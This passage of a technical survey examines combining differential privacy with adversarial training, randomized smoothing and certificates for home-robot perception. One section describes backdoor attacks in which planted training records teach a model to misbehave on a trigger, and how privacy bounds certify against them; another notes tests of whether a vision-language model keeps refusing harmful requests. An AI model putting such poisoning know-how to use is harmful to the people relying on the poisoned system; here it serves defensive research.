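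They also rotated the private images to make them differ from the public ones. A network pretrained on upright CIFAR-10 photos and privately fine-tuned on rotated ones scored 91% with no rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 43% at 45 degrees. These accuracies are for images without adversarial perturbations, but a network that loses so much of the benefit of pretraining is unlikely to keep its robustness. A camera on a robot's wrist tilts with the arm and sees objects from angles that are rare in public photos.

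A robot maker should check for the collapse under fog and brightness first, because a kitchen lamp can cause it without any attacker. If untrained background weights are the cause, a network trained on varied photos should degrade less than one trained on digits. But robot cameras also have fixed regions in their images. A wrist camera shows the gripper in the same part of every frame, and a base camera may always show the same strip of floor. The maker can test for the problem by brightening, darkening and shifting public kitchen images and comparing the private network with an ordinary one on them.

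There is even less evidence for control policies. A private policy with noisy weights might be easier to push off course, and the effect of each small push would carry over into later steps. The studies of private policies described earlier measured rewards and task scores without an attacker, and the studies of robust policies did not measure privacy leakage.

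## Adversarial examples inside private training

The most direct way to give one network both adversarial robustness and differential privacy is to attack each training image just before DP-SGD computes its gradient. Bu, Li and Zhao proposed this method in 2021 and called it DP-Adv. The attack does not increase ε as long as the program processes each record separately, but several common adversarial training techniques mix records together, which invalidates the privacy guarantee.

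### The algorithm

*Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) sets out the steps of DP-Adv. Only step 2 is new compared with DP-SGD.

1. Draw a random batch, in which every record appears with probability *q*.
2. Run an attack such as PGD on each image *x*ᵢ against the current weights, and replace the image with the resulting adversarial example *x*ᵢ′. The label stays the same.
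3. Compute the gradient on each adversarial example separately, then clip, add noise and update the weights as in DP-SGD.
4. After the last batch, compute (ε, δ) from *q*, σ and the number of training steps.

The printed algorithm divides the noisy sum by the number of records in the batch. It should use a fixed divisor instead, because the batch size depends on whether a particular record was drawn.

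The earlier two-weight example had records with gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0.8), and *C* = 1. Suppose the attack doubles the first gradient and triples the second. The first record still contributes (0.6, 0.8) after clipping. The second gradient becomes (0.9, 1.2), which clipping cuts to (0.6, 0.8). The maximum norm of any record's contribution is still 1, and the noise is the same. Clipping protects each record, but it also limits how much the network can learn from a hard example.

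### An earlier method that puts the noise in the images

StoBatch, an older method from *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020), adds the noise much earlier. It adds random noise to the training images, the network's first hidden layer and the part of the loss that uses the labels. It draws this noise once, before training, and splits the images into fixed, non-overlapping batches. It then computes adversarial examples from the noised images. Because it never returns to the originals, ε does not grow with the number of training steps, unlike in DP-SGD.

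The printed algorithm does not support that guarantee because it draws one noise pattern and adds it to every image. Differential privacy has to hold against an attacker who knows every record but one. That attacker could subtract a known image from its noised copy to get the pattern, then remove the pattern from the unknown image. The noised images are therefore not private, as the proof requires, so the stated ε does not follow, although the finished weights may still leak little.

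Drawing separate noise for each image would repair the proof, but the noise would be far too large. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 colour values, which StoBatch scales to between −1 and 1. Replacing one photo with another can change those values by up to 6,144 in total, so at ε = 2 the standard method would add noise with a scale of about 3,000 to every value.

StoBatch's robustness results also look too good. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, its accuracy fell by less than five points on average as the attack radius grew from about 6 pixel steps to 64, a change that can halve an image's contrast. For comparison, Bu and Zhang adversarially trained a network without privacy on strong pretrained features, and its accuracy fell from 67.0% at γ = 8 to 20.7% at γ = 16. Accuracy that hardly depends on the radius suggests gradient masking, and all four attacks that Phan and colleagues used rely on gradients. Noised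 inputs are attractive because the same noise can also support a proof of robustness. Tang (2021) takes up this idea in another form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy and Adversarial Robustness*.

### Why the privacy budget stays the same

For DP-Adv the privacy argument is short. Let *z*ᵢ be record *i* (the image and its label), θ the current weights and *r*ᵢ the random point where the attack starts. The record's contribution to the update is

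*c*ᵢ = clip(∇*L*(θ, attack(*z*ᵢ, θ, *r*ᵢ)))

where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights and "clip" shortens it to length *C* if necessary. No other record appears in the formula. If the maker removes record *j*, every other contribution in that step stays exactly as it was, and the sum changes by *c*ⱼ, whose length is at most *C*. The proof for DP-SGD needs no other fact about the gradients, so the same *q*, σ and number of steps give the same ε.

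The weights θ depend on the other records only through earlier noisy sums, whose privacy loss the accountant has already counted. The rules for adding up privacy loss allow each step to depend on everything released before it. The adversarial images must stay inside the training program, because at γ = 8 an adversarial example is nearly identical to the original photo.

The attack preserves the privacy guarantee only because it processes each record separately. Thakkar and colleagues instead justify the method by the post-processing rule, which says that no computation on a private result can weaken its guarantee, but that rule doesn't apply because the attack comes before the noise. Preparing data before private training can easily break the guarantee. If a program deletes near-duplicates, for instance, removing one photo can bring another back into the dataset.

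For the kitchen robot, *z*ᵢ would be a whole demonstration. The program could attack every sampled frame, or compute a single patch that causes the model to make errors on all of the demonstration's frames, as long as it clips only once per demonstration.

### The group-privacy objection

Anonymous reviewers of a 2022 conference submission on DP-Adv objected that the network trains on many adversarial copies of each image, which together might reveal far more about the original than one copy would. Thakkar and colleagues repeat this objection. Each pass through the data makes a new copy, so the network trains on about 200 copies of an image in 200 passes. Under group privacy, a guarantee of ε = 3 for each copy would become ε = 600 for the image.

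DP-Adv's accountant counts every step in which the original image might take part, and each time the image does take part, it contributes one clipped gradient. Ordinary DP-SGD also computes about 200 different gradients from one image in 200 passes, because the weights change between passes. The attack changes only how the program computes each gradient from the image. The objection would be correct if the program stored the copies as 200 separate records and the accountant protected each one separately.

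Thakkar and colleagues tested the objection by running membership inference on each CIFAR-10 class separately, and found accuracies of 50% to 52%. This test does not address the objection, which concerns copies of one photo, because a class consists of different photos. They also suggest that training data that changes in every pass may not fit the usual definition of differential privacy, and call for a rigorous analysis. The derivation above resolves that concern for the algorithm as printed, with a fixed divisor, but it does not show that a particular program follows the algorithm.

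### What breaks the argument

Many training recipes use a clean and an adversarial version of each image, or several adversarial ones. If the program clips each version separately, four versions of one image can shift the sum by 4*C*, while the noise is still σ*C*. In the earlier example with 10,000 records, 1,000 steps and batches of 1,000, a noise multiplier of 3.2 gave ε ≈ 5. With four separately clipped versions, the effective noise multiplier is 0.8, and the same approximation gives ε ≈ 47, which is an underestimate at so little noise. Averaging the four gradients and clipping the average restores the original guarantee. TRADES also keeps the guarantee if the program clips the combined gradient of both terms in its loss.

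**Batch normalisation.** An attack that runs through an active batch normalisation layer produces adversarial examples that depend on the other images in the batch, so records influence each other before the program computes any weight gradients. The layers need to be frozen or replaced during the attack as well as the update.

**A patch shared by the batch.** A patch that works on many images is a stronger threat than one made for a single image, so an engineer may want to optimise one patch over the whole batch. Adding one record then changes the patch, which changes the gradient of every other record. Each clipped gradient can move by up to 2*C*, so in a batch with 200 other records the sum can change by up to 401*C* instead of *C*. The engineer can avoid this by computing the shared patch on public kitchen images. Computing a separate patch for each training image, as in the detector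 recipe that Li and colleagues tested, also keeps the limit at *C*.

**Weight perturbation.** AWP uses the whole batch to compute how it shifts the weights, so one record can affect all the gradients. The program could instead compute the shift from public images, or from the previous step's noisy gradient, which is already included in the privacy accounting. DeMem has a similar problem because it weights each record by how far its loss is from the batch average.

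"Free" adversarial training saves time by updating the weights several times on each batch and carrying the image changes over to the next batch. Each repeated update uses the same records again, and the carried-over changes pass information between batches without noise.

Adversarial training adds settings to tune, such as the radius and the number and size of attack steps. Trying five radii with four learning rates takes 20 training runs. If each run on the private data has ε = 1, simply adding them gives a total of 20, even if the maker keeps only one model. Methods that randomise the number of runs and release only the best model can lower the total to a few times the ε of one run. Bu and Zhang chose the learning rate and clipping norm by grid search, and the ε they quote appears to be that of a single run. This is harmless on a public benchmark, but a robot maker would have to count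 the search in its ε or run it on public data. They also found that very small clipping norms work well throughout, so of the two settings only the learning rate needs tuning.

### What both defences cost on small images

Thakkar and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional blocks on three standard image sets, using each defence alone and then both together. They set the privacy budget at ε = 3 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 1 for the two greyscale sets. The table gives clean and robust accuracy.

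| Images | γ | Private only, clean | Adversarial only, clean | Adversarial only, robust | Both, clean | Both, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 64 | 94.67% | 99.11% | 94.59% | 94.70% | 73.15% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 38 | 81.85% | 85.72% | 76.71% | 72.50% | 46.99% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 8 | 54.62% | 65.97% | 33.69% | 43.08% | 24.37% |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with both privacy and adversarial examples misclassified more than half of the unaltered photos and three quarters of the attacked ones. Adding privacy to adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 23 points and robust accuracy by 9. On digits, clean accuracy was no lower than with privacy alone, but robust accuracy was 21 points lower than with adversarial training alone. Thakkar and colleagues do not report robust accuracy for the network trained only with privacy, so it is unclear how much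 robustness the adversarial examples added to a private network.

These networks were probably far from the best possible. The combined runs reused the settings of the separate runs, all with the same learning rate, and small networks do badly in adversarial training. It is also hard to choose a network size that suits both defences, because adversarial training benefits from many weights and DP-SGD from few.

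Membership inference did no better than chance on any network trained with DP-SGD. The table gives the share of correct guesses, where 50% is chance.

| Images | No defence | Adversarial only | Private only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.80% | 51.73% | 50.01% | 50.37% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.87% | 50.87% | 50.58% | 50.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.19% | 77.74% | 50.23% | 50.08% |

The CIFAR-10 row is reassuring, because private training removed a leak that adversarial training had made worse. The attack was weak, though. It compares the network's confidence with a threshold, and on the CIFAR-10 network with both defences it labelled 99% of the training images as members and was right about half the time overall. Average accuracy, like the AUC, can also hide a few images that an attack recognises with certainty. The results fit the derivation but could not have exposed a small error in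 it, because a guarantee of ε = 3 by itself would permit up to 95% correct guesses.

Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, report the undefended baseline missing from the first table. On MNIST, their network had a clean accuracy of 99.03% with neither defence, 99.20% with adversarial training, 96.10% with private training at ε = 3.8 and 94.43% with both. Adversarial training alone did not lower clean accuracy, but it lowered the private network's by 1.7 points. They also found that adversarial training improved robustness slightly less in private networks than in non-private ones, and that this gap was wider on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

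### Why the combination needs more data

Part of the loss is unavoidable for at least one simple type of model. *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary, such as the three-pixel detector described earlier. The paper assumes that every input has length at most 1, that some flat boundary keeps a distance of at least γ from all of them, and that the learned classifier must withstand changes of up to 0.9γ. Distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. A learner that must be robust but not private, or private but not robust, needs about 1/γ² examples. A learner that must be both, and must output a flat boundary, needs at least about √*d*/γ examples, or about *d* if that is fewer, where *d* is the number of input values.

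Ignoring constants, for a camera image with 150,000 values and γ = 0.1, about 100 examples are enough to achieve either property alone, but achieving both takes about 3,900.

The proof is easiest to follow for δ = 0. Ghazi and colleagues construct a large family of tasks, each with one positive and one negative point. The two points lie slightly more than γ from the centre in opposite directions, and the directions of different tasks are almost perpendicular. The positive point of one task is therefore about 1.4γ from the negative point of another. Their midpoint is within 0.9γ of both, so a robust classifier for the first task must label it positive and one for the second must label it negative. Since no classifier can be robust on both tasks, the learner has to identify the right task among a number that grows exponentially with *d*, and a private learner needs data in proportion to *d*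 to do this.

The bound describes the worst case and does not cover deep networks, but it explains why a dataset large enough for either defence alone may be too small for both. This is a serious concern for a robot maker with a few hundred demonstrations.

Hayes and colleagues studied how quickly training progresses on a similar problem. In their bound on the training loss, the privacy noise adds terms proportional to *d*σ², and the attack adds terms that grow sharply as the radius approaches the distance between the data and the boundary. The two effects mostly add rather than multiply. The researchers also trained 2,500 small models with clipping but no noise. A large radius and a small clipping norm both made the loss surface more sharply curved, and models with sharply curved loss surfaces did worse on new images. Another 2,500 models trained with full differential privacy showed the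 same pattern.

### Starting from pretrained features

Bu and Zhang report the best published accuracies for adversarial training combined with differential privacy. For these runs, they trained the last layer of their pretrained network on adversarial examples with γ = 2. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training of the last layer | Clean | γ = 2 | γ = 4 | γ = 8 |
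|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, ε = 2, unaltered images | 89.69% | 81.05% | 68.85% | 39.63% |
| Private, ε = 2, adversarial examples | 90.46% | 83.83% | 75.56% | 53.61% |
| Private, ε = 4, adversarial examples | 91.12% | 85.28% | 77.73% | 56.90% |
| Private, ε = 8, adversarial examples | 91.70% | 86.12% | 78.62% | 57.84% |
| Not private, adversarial examples | 93.42% | 89.07% | 83.07% | 66.99% |

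At ε = 2, adversarial examples raised robust accuracy by 7 points at γ = 4 and 14 points at γ = 8, without lowering clean accuracy. Training privately at that budget lowered clean accuracy by 3 points and robust accuracy at γ = 8 by 13 points. With a similar budget and the same radius, the pretrained private network was more than twice as robust as the one Thakkar and colleagues trained from scratch, so pretraining matters far more here than the difference between ε = 2 and ε = 8.

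The benefit depended on how the attacker's change was measured. Bu and Zhang trained the ε = 2 network on adversarial examples with a radius of 0.25, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Under attacks at a radius of 0.5, it did no better than the network trained on unaltered images (70.5% versus 72.0%), and at a radius of 1 it did worse (38.6% versus 46.3%). A maker should therefore test a network against larger attacks than those used in training, and against other kinds of attack.

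### The computing cost of each step

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that an epoch takes 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD as with ordinary training, because DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for every record. PGD's extra passes add to the training time but avoid this slowdown, because the attack needs gradients only with respect to the images, and an ordinary pass over the batch computes one for each image.

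If an ordinary training step takes one unit of time, ten steps of PGD take about 10 units and the private update takes 10 to 30, for a total of 20 to 40. The attack makes private training take 1.3 to 2 times as long. Using several adversarial copies of each record takes much longer, because every copy has to go through the slow per-record computation. Cresswell warns that such copies sharply increase both time and memory.

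Adversarial examples still take a lot of computation when only the last layer is trained. Without an attack, the program can run each image through the frozen layers once and store the result, so private training of the last layer takes very little computation. An attack changes the image at every step, so the program has to run the whole network again each time.

Strong attacks can make training impractically slow. Phan and colleagues estimated that 600 passes through CIFAR-10 with a 200-step attack would take over 30 days if the program processed one batch at a time. Splitting the work across four graphics processors cut this to about three days.

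### Reweighting records instead of altering them

Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst change to each input. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares it for the worst shift in the mix of inputs, for example a customer whose kitchen is much darker than most kitchens in the training data. One common version minimises

λ · ln[ (1/*n*) · Σᵢ exp(*L*ᵢ / λ) ]

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on record *i* and λ controls how strongly training favours hard records. The weight of each record in the update is exp(*L*ᵢ/λ) divided by the sum of this term over all records. With λ = 1 and three records whose losses are 0.2, 0.2 and 2, the hard record gets 75% of the weight and the others about 12% each. Without the hard record, the other two would get 50% each.

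The privacy argument for DP-Adv fails for DRO because every record's weight depends on all the others. *Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) handles this by keeping noisy running estimates of the quantities that involve all the records. Most updates add only the change since the previous step, which is usually small and so needs less noise. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the classes had only 100 training images each, the paper's two methods reached about 56% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 45% for an earlier private method and 68% for a non-private one. The experiments tested uneven data and included no adversarial attacks.

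In the privacy test, one of the two methods had a membership inference AUC of 0.97 at every budget from ε = 0.1 to ε = 10. At ε = 0.1, a valid guarantee with a negligible δ caps the AUC at about 0.525 if members and non-members come from the same mix of data. If the non-members came from the balanced test set, an attacker could reach an AUC of about 0.74 by guessing that images from the common classes were members. That could account for most of the other method's AUC of about 0.8, but not for 0.97. Other possible explanations include an error in the code and a pretraining stage that the guarantee does not cover. Nobody should rely on the stated ε until someone has explained the result.

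*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) aims to raise accuracy on the worst of several known groups of records. The program computes each group's loss, adds noise to it and counts this release against the privacy budget. It can then use the noisy losses to decide which groups to weight more heavily without using more of the budget. Multiplying a record's gradient by its group's weight before clipping keeps the DP-SGD guarantee, but clipping may cancel the extra weight. The paper's preferred method instead draws more records from the hard groups and adjusts each group's clipping norm so that every group has the same privacy loss per step. It had higher accuracy on the worst group than earlier methods without lowering average accuracy.

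For a robot, the groups could be dark and bright kitchens. The guarantee protects a record's contents but not which group it belongs to, so a maker should not define groups by anything a family would want to keep private, such as whether someone in the home uses a wheelchair. The same approach could make a shared adversarial patch private. The program would clip each record's influence on the patch, add noise and count the patch against the privacy budget, leaving less of the budget for the weights.

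### No robot among the tested models

The studies of DP adversarial training described here all used image classifiers, on digits, clothing or small photos. None trained a robot, drone or driving model with both defences or measured closed-loop performance. In the nearest control work, *A Distributionally Robust Optimal Control Approach for Differentially Private Dynamical Systems*, Jang, Teranishi and Kim (2026) consider a machine that sends its measurements to an untrusted server, which computes the control commands. The machine adds noise to hide its movements, and the server plans for the worst noise distribution in a given set. This method protects live data, not training records, and uses neither adversarial training nor DP-SGD.

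The privacy derivation also applies to a VLA model, but only some parts of the robust training methods for policies are compatible with it. RobustVLA's search for the worst action error uses one recorded action at a time, so it works with clipping once per demonstration. Its bandit would break the privacy guarantee, because it chooses image alterations by the average loss they caused on earlier records, and that average contains no noise. The maker could instead run the bandit on public demonstrations and then fix the mix of alterations. STRONG-VLA's schedule of increasingly severe alterations is compatible with the guarantee if the maker sets it in advance.

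How much accuracy a private and robust policy would lose is unknown, but the cosine similarity of 0.09 that Xie and colleagues measured between OpenVLA's gradients on clean data and on altered instructions gives a rough idea of how much more data it would need. Suppose a program averages a clean and an altered gradient of equal length for each demonstration, then clips the average to *C*. The clipped gradient's component along the clean gradient is about 0.74*C*, compared with the full *C* when training on clean data alone. The noise is the same in both cases, so the maker would need about a third more demonstrations to keep the same ratio of noise to signal on the clean task, assuming that gradients from single demonstrations conflict as much as the ones Xie and colleagues measured. The kitchen robot's 10,000 demonstrations might be enough to make up for the weaker signal, but a dataset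 of 200 was already too small for private training alone.

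## Splitting the two defences between training stages

DP adversarial training runs both defences at every private step, which is slow and rules out any technique that mixes records. A maker can instead give each defence its own stage. Work on public data before the private stage uses no privacy budget, and by the post-processing rule, neither does anything the maker does to the finished private weights. The maker can therefore add robustness before private training, through pretraining, or after it, through extra computation on the running robot.

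### Robust layers first, a private last layer second

A robot maker can adversarially train a whole network on public images, freeze most of it, and then train a small last part on private recordings with DP-SGD. The public stage can use the techniques that would break the privacy guarantee in DP adversarial training, including adversarial patches shared across a batch, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) and active batch normalisation, as long as the normalisation layers are frozen before the private stage.

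A short calculation shows why freezing helps. Let *h*(*x*) be the list of features that the frozen layers compute, and suppose an attack within γ can move that list by a distance of at most κ. The last layer gives class *a* the score *w*ₐ · *h*(*x*), where *w*ₐ is a list of weights. The attack can then change the gap between the scores of classes *a* and *b* by at most

κ · ‖*w*ₐ − *w*_b‖

Private training changes only the weights *w*. With κ = 0.5 and a weight difference of length 2, an attack can shift the gap by 1. If privacy noise leaves a random error of 0.02 in each of 2,048 weights per class, the error in the weight difference has length 1.28 and is almost perpendicular to the original difference. The total length grows to 2.37 and the possible shift to 1.19, so the network loses a little robustness. If the private stage also trains the feature layers, κ changes too, with no limit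 on how far.

Bu and Zhang found that a private last layer could stay robust but fully private face networks could not. The results fit this account but do not test it. None of the networks was trained on adversarial examples during public pretraining, and the face networks were just as fragile when trained without privacy, so the private stage had no robustness to destroy. A proper test would start from an adversarially trained network and measure robust accuracy before and after private fine-tuning.

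The attacks used in adversarial training have to reach the early layers. The gesture robot's camera network is a cautionary example, because only its last few layers were adversarially trained.

A maker could also reverse the order, training privately first and then adversarially on public images. The privacy guarantee would still hold, but training on the public images might overwrite what the network learned from the private ones.

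### Pretraining that tolerates privacy noise

Public pretraining can also make a network more tolerant of DP-SGD's noise. This noise perturbs the weights, so *DPAdapter* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pretrains a network whose outputs change little when its weights change.

The idea relies on flat minima, where noise in the weights raises the loss less than it does at sharp ones. Near a minimum, the loss as a function of one weight is roughly a parabola, and zero-mean random noise with standard deviation *v* raises it on average by ½*kv*², where *k* is the curvature. With *v* = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 at a sharp minimum (*k* = 100) and by only 0.005 at a flat one (*k* = 1).

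DPAdapter builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which shifts the weights for each update as AWP does but trains on unaltered images. SAM uses the same small batch for the shift and the update, which gives a poor estimate of the direction that raises the loss most. Wang and colleagues use 5,000 images to find the shift and 50 others for the update.

One study pretrained a small network on CIFAR-100 as the public data, then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on three datasets treated as private: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and STL-10, which has only 5,000 training photos.

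| Public pretraining | Average accuracy, ε = 1 | Average accuracy, ε = 4 | STL-10 only, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.71% | 56.07% | 33.70% |
| Ordinary | 56.77% | 72.92% | 56.95% |
| SAM | 59.61% | 76.25% | 62.12% |
| DPAdapter | 61.42% | 77.09% | 63.64% |

At ε = 4, DPAdapter raised average accuracy by about four points, while plain SAM alone raised it by more than three. DPAdapter's gain was nearly seven points on STL-10 but only half a point on SVHN, a larger dataset with 73,257 training images of house numbers. The larger gain on the smaller dataset is encouraging for robots, whose datasets are small.

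The accompanying proof is less convincing. It bounds the private network's loss by a sensitivity ρ, the largest change in output per unit of change in the weights. As printed, ρ is a maximum over all possible weights, so it depends on the network's design and pretraining cannot lower it.

DPAdapter does not defend against adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues report a "robust accuracy", but they measure it by adding random noise to the weights, not by attacking inputs. They did not try AWP with adversarial images on public data, which would train the network to withstand changes to both its weights and its inputs. Their method also needs labelled public data that resembles the private data. Shifting the weights too far during pretraining hurts, because the pretrained network then loses too much accuracy.

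### Averaging over noisy copies at run time

Randomized smoothing adds robustness after training. The robot makes many copies of each camera image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. If *f* is the network and *z* is Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s* on every colour value, the smoothed answer is

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest Pr[*f*(*x* + *z*) = *c*]

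The vote comes with a proof. Suppose a share *p* of all possible noisy copies gets the winning answer, with *p* above one half. An attacker who moves the image by a distance *r* moves the whole cloud of copies by *r*. The worst case is a network that gives the winning answer on one side of a flat boundary, with the attacker pushing straight towards it. The winning share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it stays above one half as long as

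*r* < *s* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The right-hand side is the certified radius, which is 0.32 when *s* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9. No attack within this radius can change the smoothed answer.

The robot cannot know *p* exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from the copies it runs. The table gives the best case, in which every copy agrees, with a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on *p* | Certified radius |
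|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50 *s* |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46 *s* |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20 *s* |

Distance here is the square root of the summed squared changes, with colour values between 0 and 1, so a fixed radius covers smaller changes per pixel as images grow. A radius of 0.25 covers every attack up to γ ≈ 1.2 on a CIFAR-10 photo, but only up to γ ≈ 0.16, less than a sixth of one pixel step, on a 224-by-224 camera image. Printed patches fall far outside this radius. A 22-by-22 patch covers about 1% of the camera image, and changing each of its colour values by 0.5 moves the image a distance of 19.

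Lidar suits smoothing better because a scan has fewer values. With 5 cm of noise and 100 noisy copies that all give the same prediction, the gesture robot's 541-beam scan would get a radius of 7.5 cm. That covers a 7.5 cm shift in one beam or a 3 mm shift in every beam, but not a phantom object.

### Private training that prepares for smoothing

Smoothing works badly on a network that has never seen noisy images. DP-CERT, the method in *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ghomi and colleagues, 2023), therefore trains privately on each image and several noisy copies of it. It averages their gradients and clips the average once, which keeps the DP-SGD guarantee. After training, the network runs with smoothing.

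The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with *s* = 0.25. The private versions have ε = 3. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25.

| Training | Clean accuracy, without smoothing | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.79% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 89.74% | 3.3% |
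| DP-SGD with noisy copies | 87.61% | 41.8% |
| DP-SGD with adversarial copies | 87.89% | 44.3% |
| DP-SGD with noisy copies and a stability penalty | 88.53% | 41.6% |

Training on noisy copies raised certified accuracy from 3.3% to 41.8% and lowered clean accuracy by two points. The network still has no certificate for more than half of the photos, even against perturbations too small to see. Wu and colleagues did not train a non-private network on noisy copies, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the shortfall comes from privacy.

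Adversarial copies were 2.5 points better at this noise level but about four points worse at *s* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. They also take much longer to compute, and Wu and colleagues advise against them in private training. Plain noise is enough, and a few copies per image work as well as many. For fine-tuning a pretrained network, Wu and colleagues recommend the stability penalty, which penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and noisy versions, much as TRADES does.

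They also looked at single test images. On digits, plain DP-SGD left a distinct group of images where the loss changed very steeply with the input. They think the likely cause is clipping, which limits how much a network can learn from rare, hard examples. For a home robot, a rare example could be a person lying on the floor. Average figures can hide the weakness, so the robot's maker should check certified radii on such scenes separately.

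### The same mathematics without the same protection

An engineer may come across a robustness certificate stated in terms of ε and δ and take it for a privacy guarantee. PixelDP, which Lecuyer and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the best-known example. It adds noise inside the network at run time and applies the DP inequality to two versions of one image, *x* and *x′*, where DP training applies it to two training sets:

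Pr[answer *c* on *x*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[answer *c* on *x′*] + δ

If the winning answer has probability *p*₁ and the runner-up *p*₂, the inequality caps how far an attacker can lower one and raise the other. The winner stays ahead whenever

*p*₁ > e^(2ε) · *p*₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01, *p*₁ = 0.8 and *p*₂ = 0.2, the right side is 0.57, so the answer is safe.

This argument does not involve the training data. The weights are fixed before the robot draws any noise, so a network that had memorised all 200 homes could earn the same certificate. Bu and Zhang make the same distinction. A maker who reads "(ε, δ)" in a supplier's documents should ask which two things the inequality compares.

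### Hiding details of what the camera sees

*Robust Privacy* uses smoothing certificates to hide the camera's input from anyone who sees only the model's prediction. If the certificate can fail with probability α, an observer guessing which of two inputs within the certified radius produced the prediction is right with probability at most 1/2 + α/2.

How much privacy smoothing provides depends on what a given distance between inputs represents. In one experiment, a classifier flagged high-risk patients, and an attacker who knew everything about a patient except age used the flag to narrow down the age. Without smoothing, the attacker was left with a typical range of 23.5 years. The strongest smoothing widened it to 30 years but lowered accuracy from 100% to 84%. For a camera image, a radius of 0.25 hides only differences too small to see, so the output "person in the kitchen" still reveals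 that someone is there.

Smoothing did much more against model inversion. The attacker saw only the name a face classifier returned, and reconstructed each victim's face by making small changes to a synthetic image and watching when the name changed. Smoothing over 100 copies cut successful reconstructions from 73% to 21%, and the classifier was 98.4% accurate. DP-SGD reached a similar rate (17%) only when its accuracy fell to 61.7%.

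This is a weak comparison with private training, because the DP-SGD networks had ε between 3 million and 115 million. The unprotected classifier also scored exactly 100% on the accuracy test, so the test photos may well have come from its training set, which would favour a network that memorises.

Someone who buys the kitchen robot may be able to copy its weights, and an attacker who has the weights can skip the smoothing. Smoothing therefore suits a model that stays on the maker's server. The maker can combine it with DP training there without weakening either guarantee, and a DP-CERT network already has both. *Robust Privacy* leaves the combination to future work, and the open question is how accurate the combined model would be.

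### Certificates against planted training data

DP training limits how much any single record can affect the model, including a record planted by an attacker. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds training examples that teach the model to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a certain sticker on a cupboard.

Suppose private training has a 90% chance of producing a model that answers "person" for some photo. At ε = 0.5 and negligible δ, one planted record can raise the chance of a different answer from 10% to at most 10% × e^0.5, or 16%. The limit is 27% for two records, 45% for three and 74% for four. "Person" therefore remains the majority answer after any three records are planted.

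*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends this to an attacker who also alters the image at run time. Smoothing noise protects against the altered image, and standard privacy-accounting software combines the two effects. Using the whole range of (ε, δ) pairs that DP-SGD satisfies, instead of one pair, gives tighter certificates.

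The experiments fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 with σ = 3 and batches of 128. A Gaussian approximation, which the paper found accurate at such settings, gives a rough estimate of how many changed training photos a prediction can withstand. After eight passes through the data, a prediction that 90% of models share should stay the same if an attacker adds or removes up to about 26 photos from the set of 50,000. If the attacker can also move the test image by a distance equal to *s*, the limit falls to about 16. This training has ε ≈ 0.16 per photo. At ε = 3, the approximation gives a limit of one planted record.

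The certificate applies to the majority vote of many trained models, so it does not cover a robot that runs only one of them. Training and releasing 100 models would also raise ε from about 0.16 to 1.9. A malicious household in the kitchen robot's data controls 50 demonstrations, which is more than these certificates would cover if the privacy unit were a single demonstration.

### What a robot can afford

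Smoothing takes too long for most robot control. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat a robot's commands, such as "base forward" or "gripper open", as classes that can be chosen by a vote over noisy copies of the input. They tested whether LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, kept refusing harmful requests. On four data-centre graphics processors, a vote took about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 copies, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000.

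Smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of each input, and a robot that acts ten times a second has only a tenth of a second to do this for each action. Smoothing could still protect slower choices, such as which object to pick up next. It is also a poor fit for an arm's continuous motions, because the model's outputs for the noisy copies will rarely agree on one exact motion. Small perception networks can process many copies in a batch, but at ten frames a second, a certificate with a 0.1% chance of error per frame could be wrong 36 times an hour.

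Robust pretraining adds no time per frame, so it is the better default for the kitchen robot. However, public data for the robot's own sensors is hard to find. Public photo collections are large, but few show a kitchen from a wrist camera or through a particular lidar, and the earlier experiment with rotated images showed that pretrained features quickly become less useful when the view changes. The maker could use the same hardware to record staged kitchens with paid volunteers who agree to publication.

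For the perception network, I expect the best split is to train the backbone on public data with adversarial patches, then train the last stage with differential privacy. Patch training matters because printed patches are the most likely attack in a home and smoothing does not defend against them.

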